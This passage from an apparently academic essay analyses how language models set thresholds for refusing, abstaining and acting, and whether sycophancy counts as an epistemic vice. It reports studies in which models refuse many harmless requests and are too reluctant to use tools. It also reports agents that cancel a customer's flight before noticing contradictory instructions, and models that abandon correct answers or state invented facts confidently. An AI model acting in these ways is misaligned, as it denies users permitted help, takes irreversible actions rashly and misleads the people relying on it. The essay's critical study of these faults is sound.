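This is the rule for abstention in another form, since it tells the model to answer only when the probability that a request is harmless is greater than R ÷ (1 + R). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are b ÷ (1 − b), multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is from a harmful request than from a harmless one. For two normal distributions a distance d' apart, that multiplier is e raised to the power d' × x, where x is the amount of evidence measured from the midpoint. The model should therefore refuse when x exceeds

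best c = ln[(1 − b) ÷ (b × R)] ÷ d'

The threshold should be higher when harmful requests are rarer and lower when their consequences are worse. The next table applies the formula to the same 100,000 requests, with a sensitivity of 3.29.

| Cost of answering a harmful request (R) | Best c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 83 of 100 | about 950 | 8% |
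| 1,000 | 0.00 | 95 of 100 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | −0.70 | 99 of 100 | about 17,200 | 0.6% |

The example model's threshold is right if answering a harmful request is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If it is only 100 times as bad, the model should answer about 4,000 of the harmless requests it now refuses, even though it would then also answer 12 more harmful ones. The relative harms in the bottom row may apply to a chatbot that gives laboratory advice but may not apply to one that helps with homework.

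A developer who sets the threshold on a test with the wrong base rate can make a model far too cautious. With R at 100 and half of the requests harmful, the best threshold is −1.40. If the developer kept that threshold for a public chatbot where 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the model would refuse 40% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% at the best threshold for the chatbot. Reweighting the test results corrects the predicted error rates, as it does for deference, but the developer would also have to move the threshold.

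Higher sensitivity reduces both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. If the model refused 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, its sensitivity would be 4.65. It would let 1 harmful request through instead of 5 and refuse about 1,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000.

### What instructions can change

Developers often try to correct refusals by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the effect of this on 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification, and kept the users' requests the same. In some prompts they stated a priority vaguely, and in others they gave explicit conditions or added instructions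 for doubtful cases.

Every model had a lower threshold when prompts stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. At a typical sensitivity of 2.4, a model at the lower average threshold refuses 82% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered the threshold, from 0.51 to 0.36, without reliably changing the sensitivity.

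The prompts' priorities affected sensitivity somewhat, which averaged 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with those that stressed evidence. This difference was nearly as large as the one in the threshold, but its direction varied from model to model, so a developer couldn't count on it. Sensitivity varied much more between models, from about 1 to about 4. A developer whose model has its threshold in the wrong place can therefore start by changing the system prompt, but one whose model can't tell the requests apart probably needs a different model or more training.

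Whether a threshold of 0.30 or 0.55 is better depends on the setting. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and R is 100, the best threshold for a sensitivity of 2.4 is 0.96, so the average model would refuse too readily under both kinds of prompt. If R is 1,000, the best threshold is about 0, and the model would answer too readily under both.

The results for frontier models are much less certain. The ten open models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared, 8 were harmful, so a model's hit rate changes by 12.5 percentage points if it refuses one more or one fewer of them. These samples are too small to rank the three models by sensitivity.

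Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted only outright refusals. If a model recognised a dangerous request and offered a safe alternative, they recorded a miss, so the sensitivities measure how models use refusal and may understate how well they recognise harm. A small language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with a human on only 69% of a sample from the frontier models.

### Caution about acting

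Models that use tools also have to decide whether to act, and the same two numbers can describe that decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two small models that had almost identical accuracy at deciding when to call a tool. One rarely called it, even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have. Both were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, so the first should call it more and the second less, but their accuracy scores didn't show that difference.

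To compare thresholds on a common scale, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about everyday physical situations. A question might describe a very dry room and ask whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. If v is how far the room is from normal and m is how far the tool moves it, the score for using the tool is

|v| − |v + m|

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. A very dry room is at −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so the score is +2 and the right answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the same humidifier scores −2. Every question has a computed score, so the researchers could see how much benefit each model needed before it was as likely to say yes as no.

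This point could be estimated with reasonable precision for 21 open models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It was above zero for 18 of them, so these models were too reluctant to act. The typical model said yes to only about half of the helpful actions.

Part of this reluctance was a preference for the word "no". When the researchers asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting, four of the 16 models tested this way had thresholds close to zero. The other 12 were still reluctant. An evaluator who never reversed the question would have mistaken a preference for answering "no" for caution about using the tool.

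The models also accepted actions that left things no better, such as a slight overshoot, about as often as helpful ones. Telling them to act more would therefore increase useless actions as well as helpful ones.

Dong and colleagues could move a model's threshold for acting without significantly changing its sensitivity, either by adjusting its internal signals or by training it to imitate its adjusted version. On other tests, pushing models towards acting raised accuracy for those that had started out reluctant and lowered it for those that had started out too ready to act. But a model's threshold on FLIPACT didn't consistently predict its threshold elsewhere. The 18 models are too reluctant to use humidifiers and similar tools, but an evaluator would have to test them again before concluding that they are too reluctant in other situations.

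In longer tasks with more at stake, models usually have the opposite fault. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one task of each pair, the model should act. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter or two contradictory records, so the model should decline or ask. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always declines scores zero.

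On average, models got 81% of tasks right when they should act and 59% when they should hold back. The two best models passed almost equal shares of the pairs, but in different ways.

| | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

If we count every failure on a task that called for action as wrongly holding back, Gemini and Opus have similar sensitivities, about 1.7 and 1.5. Gemini's threshold for holding back is 0.46 and Opus's is −0.04, so it takes more evidence that something is wrong to make Gemini stop. These figures are approximate, because a model may also fail such a task through incompetence.

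Liu and colleagues report that models held back about as often on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as on tasks that only asked for information. A model that took the consequences of errors into account would normally require more confidence before doing something it couldn't undo. In some runs, models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

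### Poor discrimination or a misplaced threshold?

An evaluator can tell the two faults apart by calculating how much the total penalty would fall if only the threshold moved. If R is 100, a wrong refusal counts as 1 point and an answered harmful request as 100. On 100,000 requests, the model that refuses 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests gets 4,995 points for the harmless requests it refuses and 500 for the 5 harmful ones it answers, or 5,495 in total. At the best threshold for its sensitivity, the total would be about 2,675. The misplaced threshold therefore accounts for about 2,820 points, and imperfect discrimination for the rest. The threshold is usually easier to fix.

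The calculation relies on the two normal distributions, so it is worth checking by experiment. The evaluator can run the same requests with system prompts of varying strictness and record both error rates for each. If one prompt brings both rates to an acceptable level, the threshold was the problem. If every prompt that reduces one kind of error produces too many of the other, the model can't tell the requests apart well enough.

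To test abstention in the same way, a developer can make the model answer every question, collect its confidence separately and sort the answers by confidence. If the confident answers are no more accurate than the doubtful ones, the confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and no threshold will help. If the confident answers are more accurate but the model abstains on many of them when allowed to, its threshold is too high. A model that is consistently right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can still sort its answers well, and the developer can correct its confidence afterwards. She should check the correction on new material. In Moon's study, a correction fitted to one set of questions was tested on a second set, and under a rule requiring 75% confidence it did worse than abstaining on everything.

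The outcome criterion can't separate these faults, because the evaluator applies it to one request at a time. Applying it gives a count of 4,995 wrong refusals and 5 wrong answers, but not how many of them a better threshold would have prevented. The criterion also requires a result, which an abstention doesn't provide. The evaluator can get one by asking the model for its best guess in a separate run. If the guess is wrong, abstaining avoided an error.

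Under the evidence criterion, a refusal is sound if the request gave enough reason to expect harm, considering the stakes. With R at 100, about 950 of the 4,995 wrong refusals pass because the requests looked dangerous enough to refuse. The other 4,000 or so are faults. Poor discrimination is a fault only if the model had the information and failed to use it. If a novelist and a poisoner type the same words, the request gives the model no way to tell them apart. *AgentAbstain* reports failures that are easier to call faults. In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the models' failures to hold back came after a tool had already shown them the problem.

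Applying the obstruction criterion to refusals leads to a similar conclusion, but for a different reason. The 950 wrong refusals keep harmless users from knowledge, but a model with this sensitivity can't avoid them without allowing harm that matters more. The remaining 4,000 don't give enough protection to justify them, so the habit that produces them is an epistemic flaw in that setting. If a more sensitive model is available at similar cost, some of the 950 become avoidable too.

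With abstention, no danger to others justifies the loss. If the threshold is above L ÷ (1 + L), users lose more from missing answers than they gain from avoided errors, which is the underconfidence that Cassam counts as a vice in people. If it is below that level, the additional errors harm users more than the additional answers help them. Poor discrimination obstructs knowledge at any threshold, because the model gives some users false answers and withholds good ones from others. A developer who responds by penalising errors more heavily may only get a model that abstains more, like Dolin's overcorrecting thinkers. It would make fewer errors but still fail to distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

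## Whose fault it is, and whether to call it a vice

A model that gives in to baseless objections or withholds good answers has an epistemic flaw if the habit leaves its users knowing less than they otherwise would. Calling the habit a vice also implies that whoever has it deserves criticism. With a model, it isn't obvious who should be criticized or what the criticism would achieve.

### When a failing deserves criticism

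People who sleep badly tend to be forgetful and inattentive the next day, so they learn less. *The Anatomy of Vice* uses this case to separate vices from other obstacles to knowledge. Insomnia isn't a vice because it isn't a defect of the intellect. Forgetfulness looks more like an intellectual defect, but it isn't a vice either, because nobody can reasonably criticise a person for it when insomnia causes it. If someone forgets a friend's operation because he doesn't care about her, we can criticise his indifference, but still not his forgetfulness.

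Cassam thinks a person deserves blame for a trait only if it does harm and he is responsible for it. Any epistemic flaw meets the harm condition. Responsibility is harder to establish, and it comes in two forms. One is acquisition responsibility, which a person has if he is responsible for developing the trait, for instance through his earlier choices. Zagzebski holds people responsible for their vices on this ground, because she thinks character traits take time to acquire, as when someone becomes open-minded through practice. Cassam leaves open whether this is true of virtues, but he finds it implausible for vices, because few people have to work at becoming arrogant.

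A person has revision responsibility for a trait if he can change it now through his own cognitive efforts, however he came by it. An insomniac who could cure herself with pills isn't responsible in this sense. Tanesini (2020), in *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, explains how cognitive efforts might work. Nobody can stop being arrogant at will, but people can change how they behave, and their attitudes tend to follow. She adds that, for Cassam, being unaware of a vice isn't always an excuse, because someone may be at fault for being the kind of person who would never notice it.

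The philosopher Heather Battaly describes a young man in the Swat valley who is dogmatic mainly through bad luck, because the Taliban indoctrinated him. He didn't choose to become dogmatic, and he probably can't change, since he may be unable to see his dogmatism as a problem and everyone around him encourages it. Cassam therefore doesn't blame him, but still calls his dogmatism a vice, because it defines the kind of thinker he is and so reflects badly on him. By contrast, it would be absurd to criticise a person blind from birth for lacking some knowledge, such as how things look.

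### What carries over to a model

A model's dispositions all come from training that it didn't choose, so it has no acquisition responsibility. It can correct itself within a conversation when someone points out a mistake, but its weights normally stay the same, so the next user meets the same habit. A developer can retrain the model, but the change comes from outside, like the insomniac's pills. The model is therefore in much the same position as Battaly's young man, and we can criticise it only if its habits can reflect badly on it.

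Some of Cassam's contrasts apply easily to models. A model that knows nothing about events after its training has a limit, like blindness, while a model that believes whatever users tell it is like a gullible person. It is harder to say why only the gullibility should reflect badly on the model. Tanesini finds Cassam's own explanation thin and supplements it with a theory from the philosopher David Shoemaker. On this theory, a trait belongs to someone's deep self if it causes, and fits with, what she values and cares about. Arrogance shapes what an arrogant person cares about, but short-sightedness doesn't.

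Tanesini points out that a learning disability can affect much of someone's life without shaping what they care about, so a trait's broad effect isn't enough to make it a vice. If an evaluator found that a model defers to users on every topic, she would have shown that the habit is widespread, but not that it expresses anything the model values. For that she would need evidence that the model has values, and there is no agreed way to get it.

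Battaly raises a problem for Cassam's theory that also applies to models. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that all races are equal but still tends to associate one of them with violence. If this bias reflects badly on her even though it conflicts with her beliefs, it is hard to see why short-sightedness doesn't. If it doesn't reflect badly on her, Cassam can't blame her for it, because he thinks people are to blame only for traits that reflect badly on them.

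Tanesini would let Cassam drop that requirement and define a vice as a harmful trait for which someone is either to blame or open to criticism as a thinker. The woman is to blame because she has some control over her bias. Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, instead treats implicit bias as conduct for which a person can be responsible even though it isn't a vice. Neither of Tanesini's alternatives clearly fits a model that endorses honesty when asked but flatters its users. The model lacks the control that would justify blame, and nobody has shown that it cares about anything the flattery could express.

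Tanesini also asks what people are trying to do when they accuse someone of a vice. Following Shoemaker, she distinguishes three kinds of responsibility by the responses that suit them:

- Attributability is responsibility for one's character, and other people respond to it with esteem or disdain.
- Answerability is responsibility for one's judgements, and other people respond to it by asking for reasons.
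- Accountability is responsibility for slighting others, and they respond with anger and expect some redress.

In the Jupiter exchange, the user could ask the model why it changed its answer, but its explanation might not describe what happened. She could demand an apology, but the model had already apologised when it abandoned the right answer, so another apology would be worth little. Disdain can still hold someone up as an example to avoid. In Aesop's fable, a rooster crows over a victory and an eagle carries him off. The fable works as a warning whether or not the rooster could have been humbler. A warning about a model works the same way, but saying "this model has a serious flaw" would warn people just as well as disdain.

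### Does the vice belong to the model?

The simplest position is that only agents can have vices and language models aren't agents. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models aren't epistemic agents and have nothing inside them that can test, withdraw or defend a claim. If they are right, criticising a model for gullibility makes no more sense than criticising a thermometer for a wrong reading. Their claim goes further than the evidence supports, since models withdraw claims in conversation and a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of what the most capable ones do. But this evidence concerns only behaviour, and criticism seems to require more than that.

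According to the abstract of a talk at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference held in July, combining the human preferences that developers train models on might produce a kind of collective epistemic vice. The speaker asks whether sycophancy could then count as a "non-agential" vice of the model, meaning a vice without an agent. No one seems to have published a reply yet.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a fixed habit in the model. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and, 60% of the time, prefer the one that agrees with the user. If the developer trains a model only to win such comparisons, the model does best by always agreeing, since agreeing wins more often than it loses. No rater has this habit or wanted the model to have it. Real training includes other pressures that limit this effect.

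The example supports the idea that a serious flaw can arise without a matching vice in any person, but it doesn't show that the flaw is itself a vice. Cassam's definition requires someone or something we can criticise, and here the raters have done little wrong and the model had no choice. A defender of non-agential vice has to explain how a model can be open to criticism without being an agent, or drop that requirement, in which case "vice" means the same as "epistemic flaw".

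DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, also describes a fault without an agent. He starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. DeVilling argues that a system produces bullshit in this sense whenever its training rewards it for making a good impression and not for having evidence. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may tell a customer that her package should arrive in three to five business days. He calls this "bullshit without bullshitter" and blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that human raters would prefer. In his view, raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of uncertainty.

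That seems right about one cause, but DeVilling goes too far when he says that the method gives truth no weight. Raters sometimes notice false answers and mark them down, and developers reward some answers only if an automatic check finds them correct. Kalai and colleagues' proof about birthdays shows that models can acquire a tendency to invent facts before any rater sees their answers.

In one of DeVilling's transcripts, a model states the current time in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it has no access to real-time data. DeVilling takes the apology as a belated admission of ignorance, but it could also be sycophancy, since a model that gives in to everyone would have apologised too. A tester could tell the difference by giving the model a working clock and making the same objection. The objection would then be false, so an apology would be a sign of sycophancy.

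### Or to the people who trained it?

Developers meet Cassam's conditions much more easily than models do. They can change their training methods and can know what those methods do. Cassam thinks the intelligence analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons deserve criticism for their confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analysts would have known that such biases exist, and he assumes that people can overcome them to some extent. A developer who knows that raters favour flattering answers, and who trains on their ratings without checking for sycophancy, is in a similar position.

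The philosopher Ian James Kidd has developed the related idea of epistemic corruption. He calls environments and institutions epistemically corrupting if they promote the development of epistemic vices, as Monypenny explains in *Epistemic Character Damage and Normative Contextualism*. Kidd's *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression* opens with the point that character depends on social context as well as on what is inside a person. The Taliban's influence on the young man is a clear case of epistemic corruption. A reward that favours agreement would affect a model in much the same way.

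Technology can also corrupt its users. Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026), in *The dark side of technomoral life*, complain that writers on AI ethics concentrate on virtues and neglect how new technologies can corrupt people. Their main example is academic life. A model that agrees with everything a researcher suggests might make her less willing to consider that she is wrong. She would then have a vice in the ordinary sense, whether or not the model does.

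Blaming developers can also be too simple. Cassam discusses an objection, based on Sally Haslanger's work, that explaining people's conduct by their vices ignores how their positions constrain them. A developer whose customers choose models by accuracy scores is under pressure to train a model that guesses. Cassam replies that Donald Rumsfeld's job constrained him but didn't force him to dismiss his generals' advice as ignorance. Likewise, a leaderboard may explain why a developer hesitates to reward "I don't know", but it doesn't explain a failure to measure how often the model invents answers.

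### Is "vice" the right word for a model?

Kidd (2021), in *A Case for an Historical Vice Epistemology*, suggests judging new vice-concepts by how useful they are. Names of particular vices, such as "gullible" and "stubborn", pass this test for models because each describes a recognisable pattern and helps in choosing what to test next. Names of virtues can also serve as design goals. DeVilling breaks intellectual humility down into behaviours, including expressing doubt in proportion to uncertainty and refusing to assert what the model can't justify. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* similarly lists behaviours that match the ideals of a virtuous human.

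The general word "vice" is less useful, because it adds only criticism to what "epistemic flaw" already means, a lasting fault that obstructs knowledge. Criticising the model may also draw attention away from the people who could repair it. It is better to say that the model has a flaw and to keep "vice" for people and organisations that meet Cassam's conditions. This advice would need to be reconsidered if a model could recognise its own lasting habits and change them by its own efforts.

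### The risk of accusing too soon

Accusations of vice often go wrong even when the target is a person. *Charging Others With Epistemic Vice* (Kidd, 2016) identifies two deep obstacles. First, few people grow up in conditions that would make them fully responsible as knowers. Second, an accusation works only if the critic and the target agree to some extent, and they are least likely to agree in the situations that provoke accusations. Kidd concludes that a sound practice is possible in principle but very difficult. By contrast, a model that defers to everyone will probably agree that it is sycophantic, so its agreement doesn't prove the accusation.

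Kidd calls an accusation rhetorical if the critic can't explain the reasoning behind it, and robust if she can support it. Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, shows how much support a robust accusation needs. Moral error theorists think all moral discourse is in error. Ingram's example is the charge that they are narrow-minded about naturalism, roughly the view that the natural world is all there is.

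Ingram first asks whether error theorists have done anything wrong. If error theory is true, they are right to reject their moral intuitions. He then asks whether they behave the same way in other debates. We would expect someone who is narrow-minded about naturalism to defend it in debates about numbers and consciousness too, but error theory doesn't require that. The critic could reply that error theorists are narrow-minded only about error theory, but then all we can predict from the charge is that they will defend their theory.

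The same checks apply to a model. Before calling it sycophantic, an evaluator should ask whether giving way was a mistake given the available evidence, and whether the model also gives way on other topics. She also needs a description that predicts something new, such as "gives way to unsupported objections on factual questions" rather than "gives way about Jupiter".

Cassam later warned against accusing people of epistemic vices too readily. After a 1998 paper, since retracted, suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, uptake in Britain fell below 85% by 2002, short of the 95% needed for herd immunity. Some commentators said this was because parents were gullible or dogmatic. In *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy*, Cassam uses interviews and field research to argue that this is often wrong. The parents distrusted drug companies and official advice, so they weren't generally gullible.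 Many had studied the official view at length before rejecting it, which dogmatists don't do. Some overestimated their own expertise, which Cassam does count as a vice. But he points out that even careful people can form false beliefs when misinformation is widespread.

He lists four faults in the accusers: myopia, oversimplification, overconfidence and arrogance. Myopia and oversimplification are the main dangers for someone evaluating a model. Once she has attributed a changed answer to sycophancy, she may not look for other causes, such as the model's low confidence in its first answer or an instruction in the system prompt to be agreeable.

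Cassam also thinks a false accusation can be unjust, because it treats people as passively absorbing misinformation rather than making up their own minds. Probably no one can wrong a model in this way, but a careless accusation can wrong the user. For example, an evaluator who calls a model sycophantic for accepting a nurse's correction to a drug dose has assumed that the nurse's word was worth very little.

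### Finding where the fault lies

To repair a flaw, a developer needs to know where it comes from. The table lists four places to look, starting with the easiest to check.

| Source of the fault | What points to it | Repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | The failures disappear when someone corrects the answer key, the scoring or the mix of cases | Fix the test and leave the model alone | The evaluator |
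| The system prompt | The failures disappear under a neutral prompt | Rewrite the prompt | The organisation that runs the product |
| The training reward | The failures first appear during preference training, and the reward favours bad answers | Change what earns a reward, then retrain | The developer |
| Weights formed in earlier training | The failures persist under neutral prompts and were present before preference training | Improve the training data, add a lookup tool or use another model | Mostly the developer |

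A habit that persists across all prompts is in the weights, and a bad reward may have put it there. If a developer edits the weights to remove the habit but keeps that reward, the next round of training may bring it back.

Suppose a library's chatbot abandons a correct answer in 200 of 1,000 test conversations. The library's system prompt includes the claim that the customer is always right. The evaluator makes changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and reruns the whole test after each.

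| Change | Failures left |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Correct the answer key, which used an old timetable | 160 |
| Replace the system prompt with a neutral one | 60 |
| Use the version of the model from before preference training | 15 |

In this example, 40 of the failures come from the test, 100 disappear without the prompt, 45 disappear without preference training, and 15 have some earlier cause. She has to rerun every conversation, not just the failed ones, because a model's answers vary by chance and some failures would disappear on a second try anyway.

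The evaluator can't use these numbers to divide the blame exactly. The prompt may do so much damage only because preference training taught the model to please people. She can test this by running the earlier version with the library's original prompt. If it fails only 20 times, the prompt is fairly harmless by itself. She should also check that the earlier version still accepts good corrections. It may give way less often simply because it is bad at following a conversation.

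The developer can test the reward directly by writing pairs of answers that match in length and tone, one true but unwelcome and the other false but agreeable. If the reward model, which predicts raters' preferences during training, scores the false answers higher, the reward needs to change. An outside evaluator usually can't run this test. With open models, she can sometimes compare published versions from before and after post-training, as Laubrock did for base rates. Otherwise she can report that the fault persists under neutral prompts, but she can't explain why.

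A gap between a model's probabilities and its prose is another clue. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence is accurate. But it states every answer flatly, and users who trust it are wrong 30% of the time without any warning. The model already has the information it needs to express doubt, so more facts wouldn't fix its false certainty. The developer should look at how training rewards its wording.

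DeVilling recommends telling raters to penalise unjustified assertions and reward appropriate uncertainty. He cites earlier work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but seem less helpful, so a developer may lose some users' approval. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests penalising a system that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another system. Any such change needs testing for side effects, since treatments for sycophancy can also make a model reject good corrections. Rewriting a system prompt also has limits. Gupta and Tanwisuth found with refusals that it doesn't reliably help a model tell cases apart.

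Knowing the source of a fault also helps to decide who deserves criticism. The library probably didn't know that one line in its prompt would make the chatbot abandon right answers. If the developer knew and gave no warning, the developer deserves more of the criticism. Once the library has seen the test results, it can prevent the harm by editing one sentence. If it knowingly keeps the line, then the library, though still not the chatbot, meets Cassam's conditions for blame.
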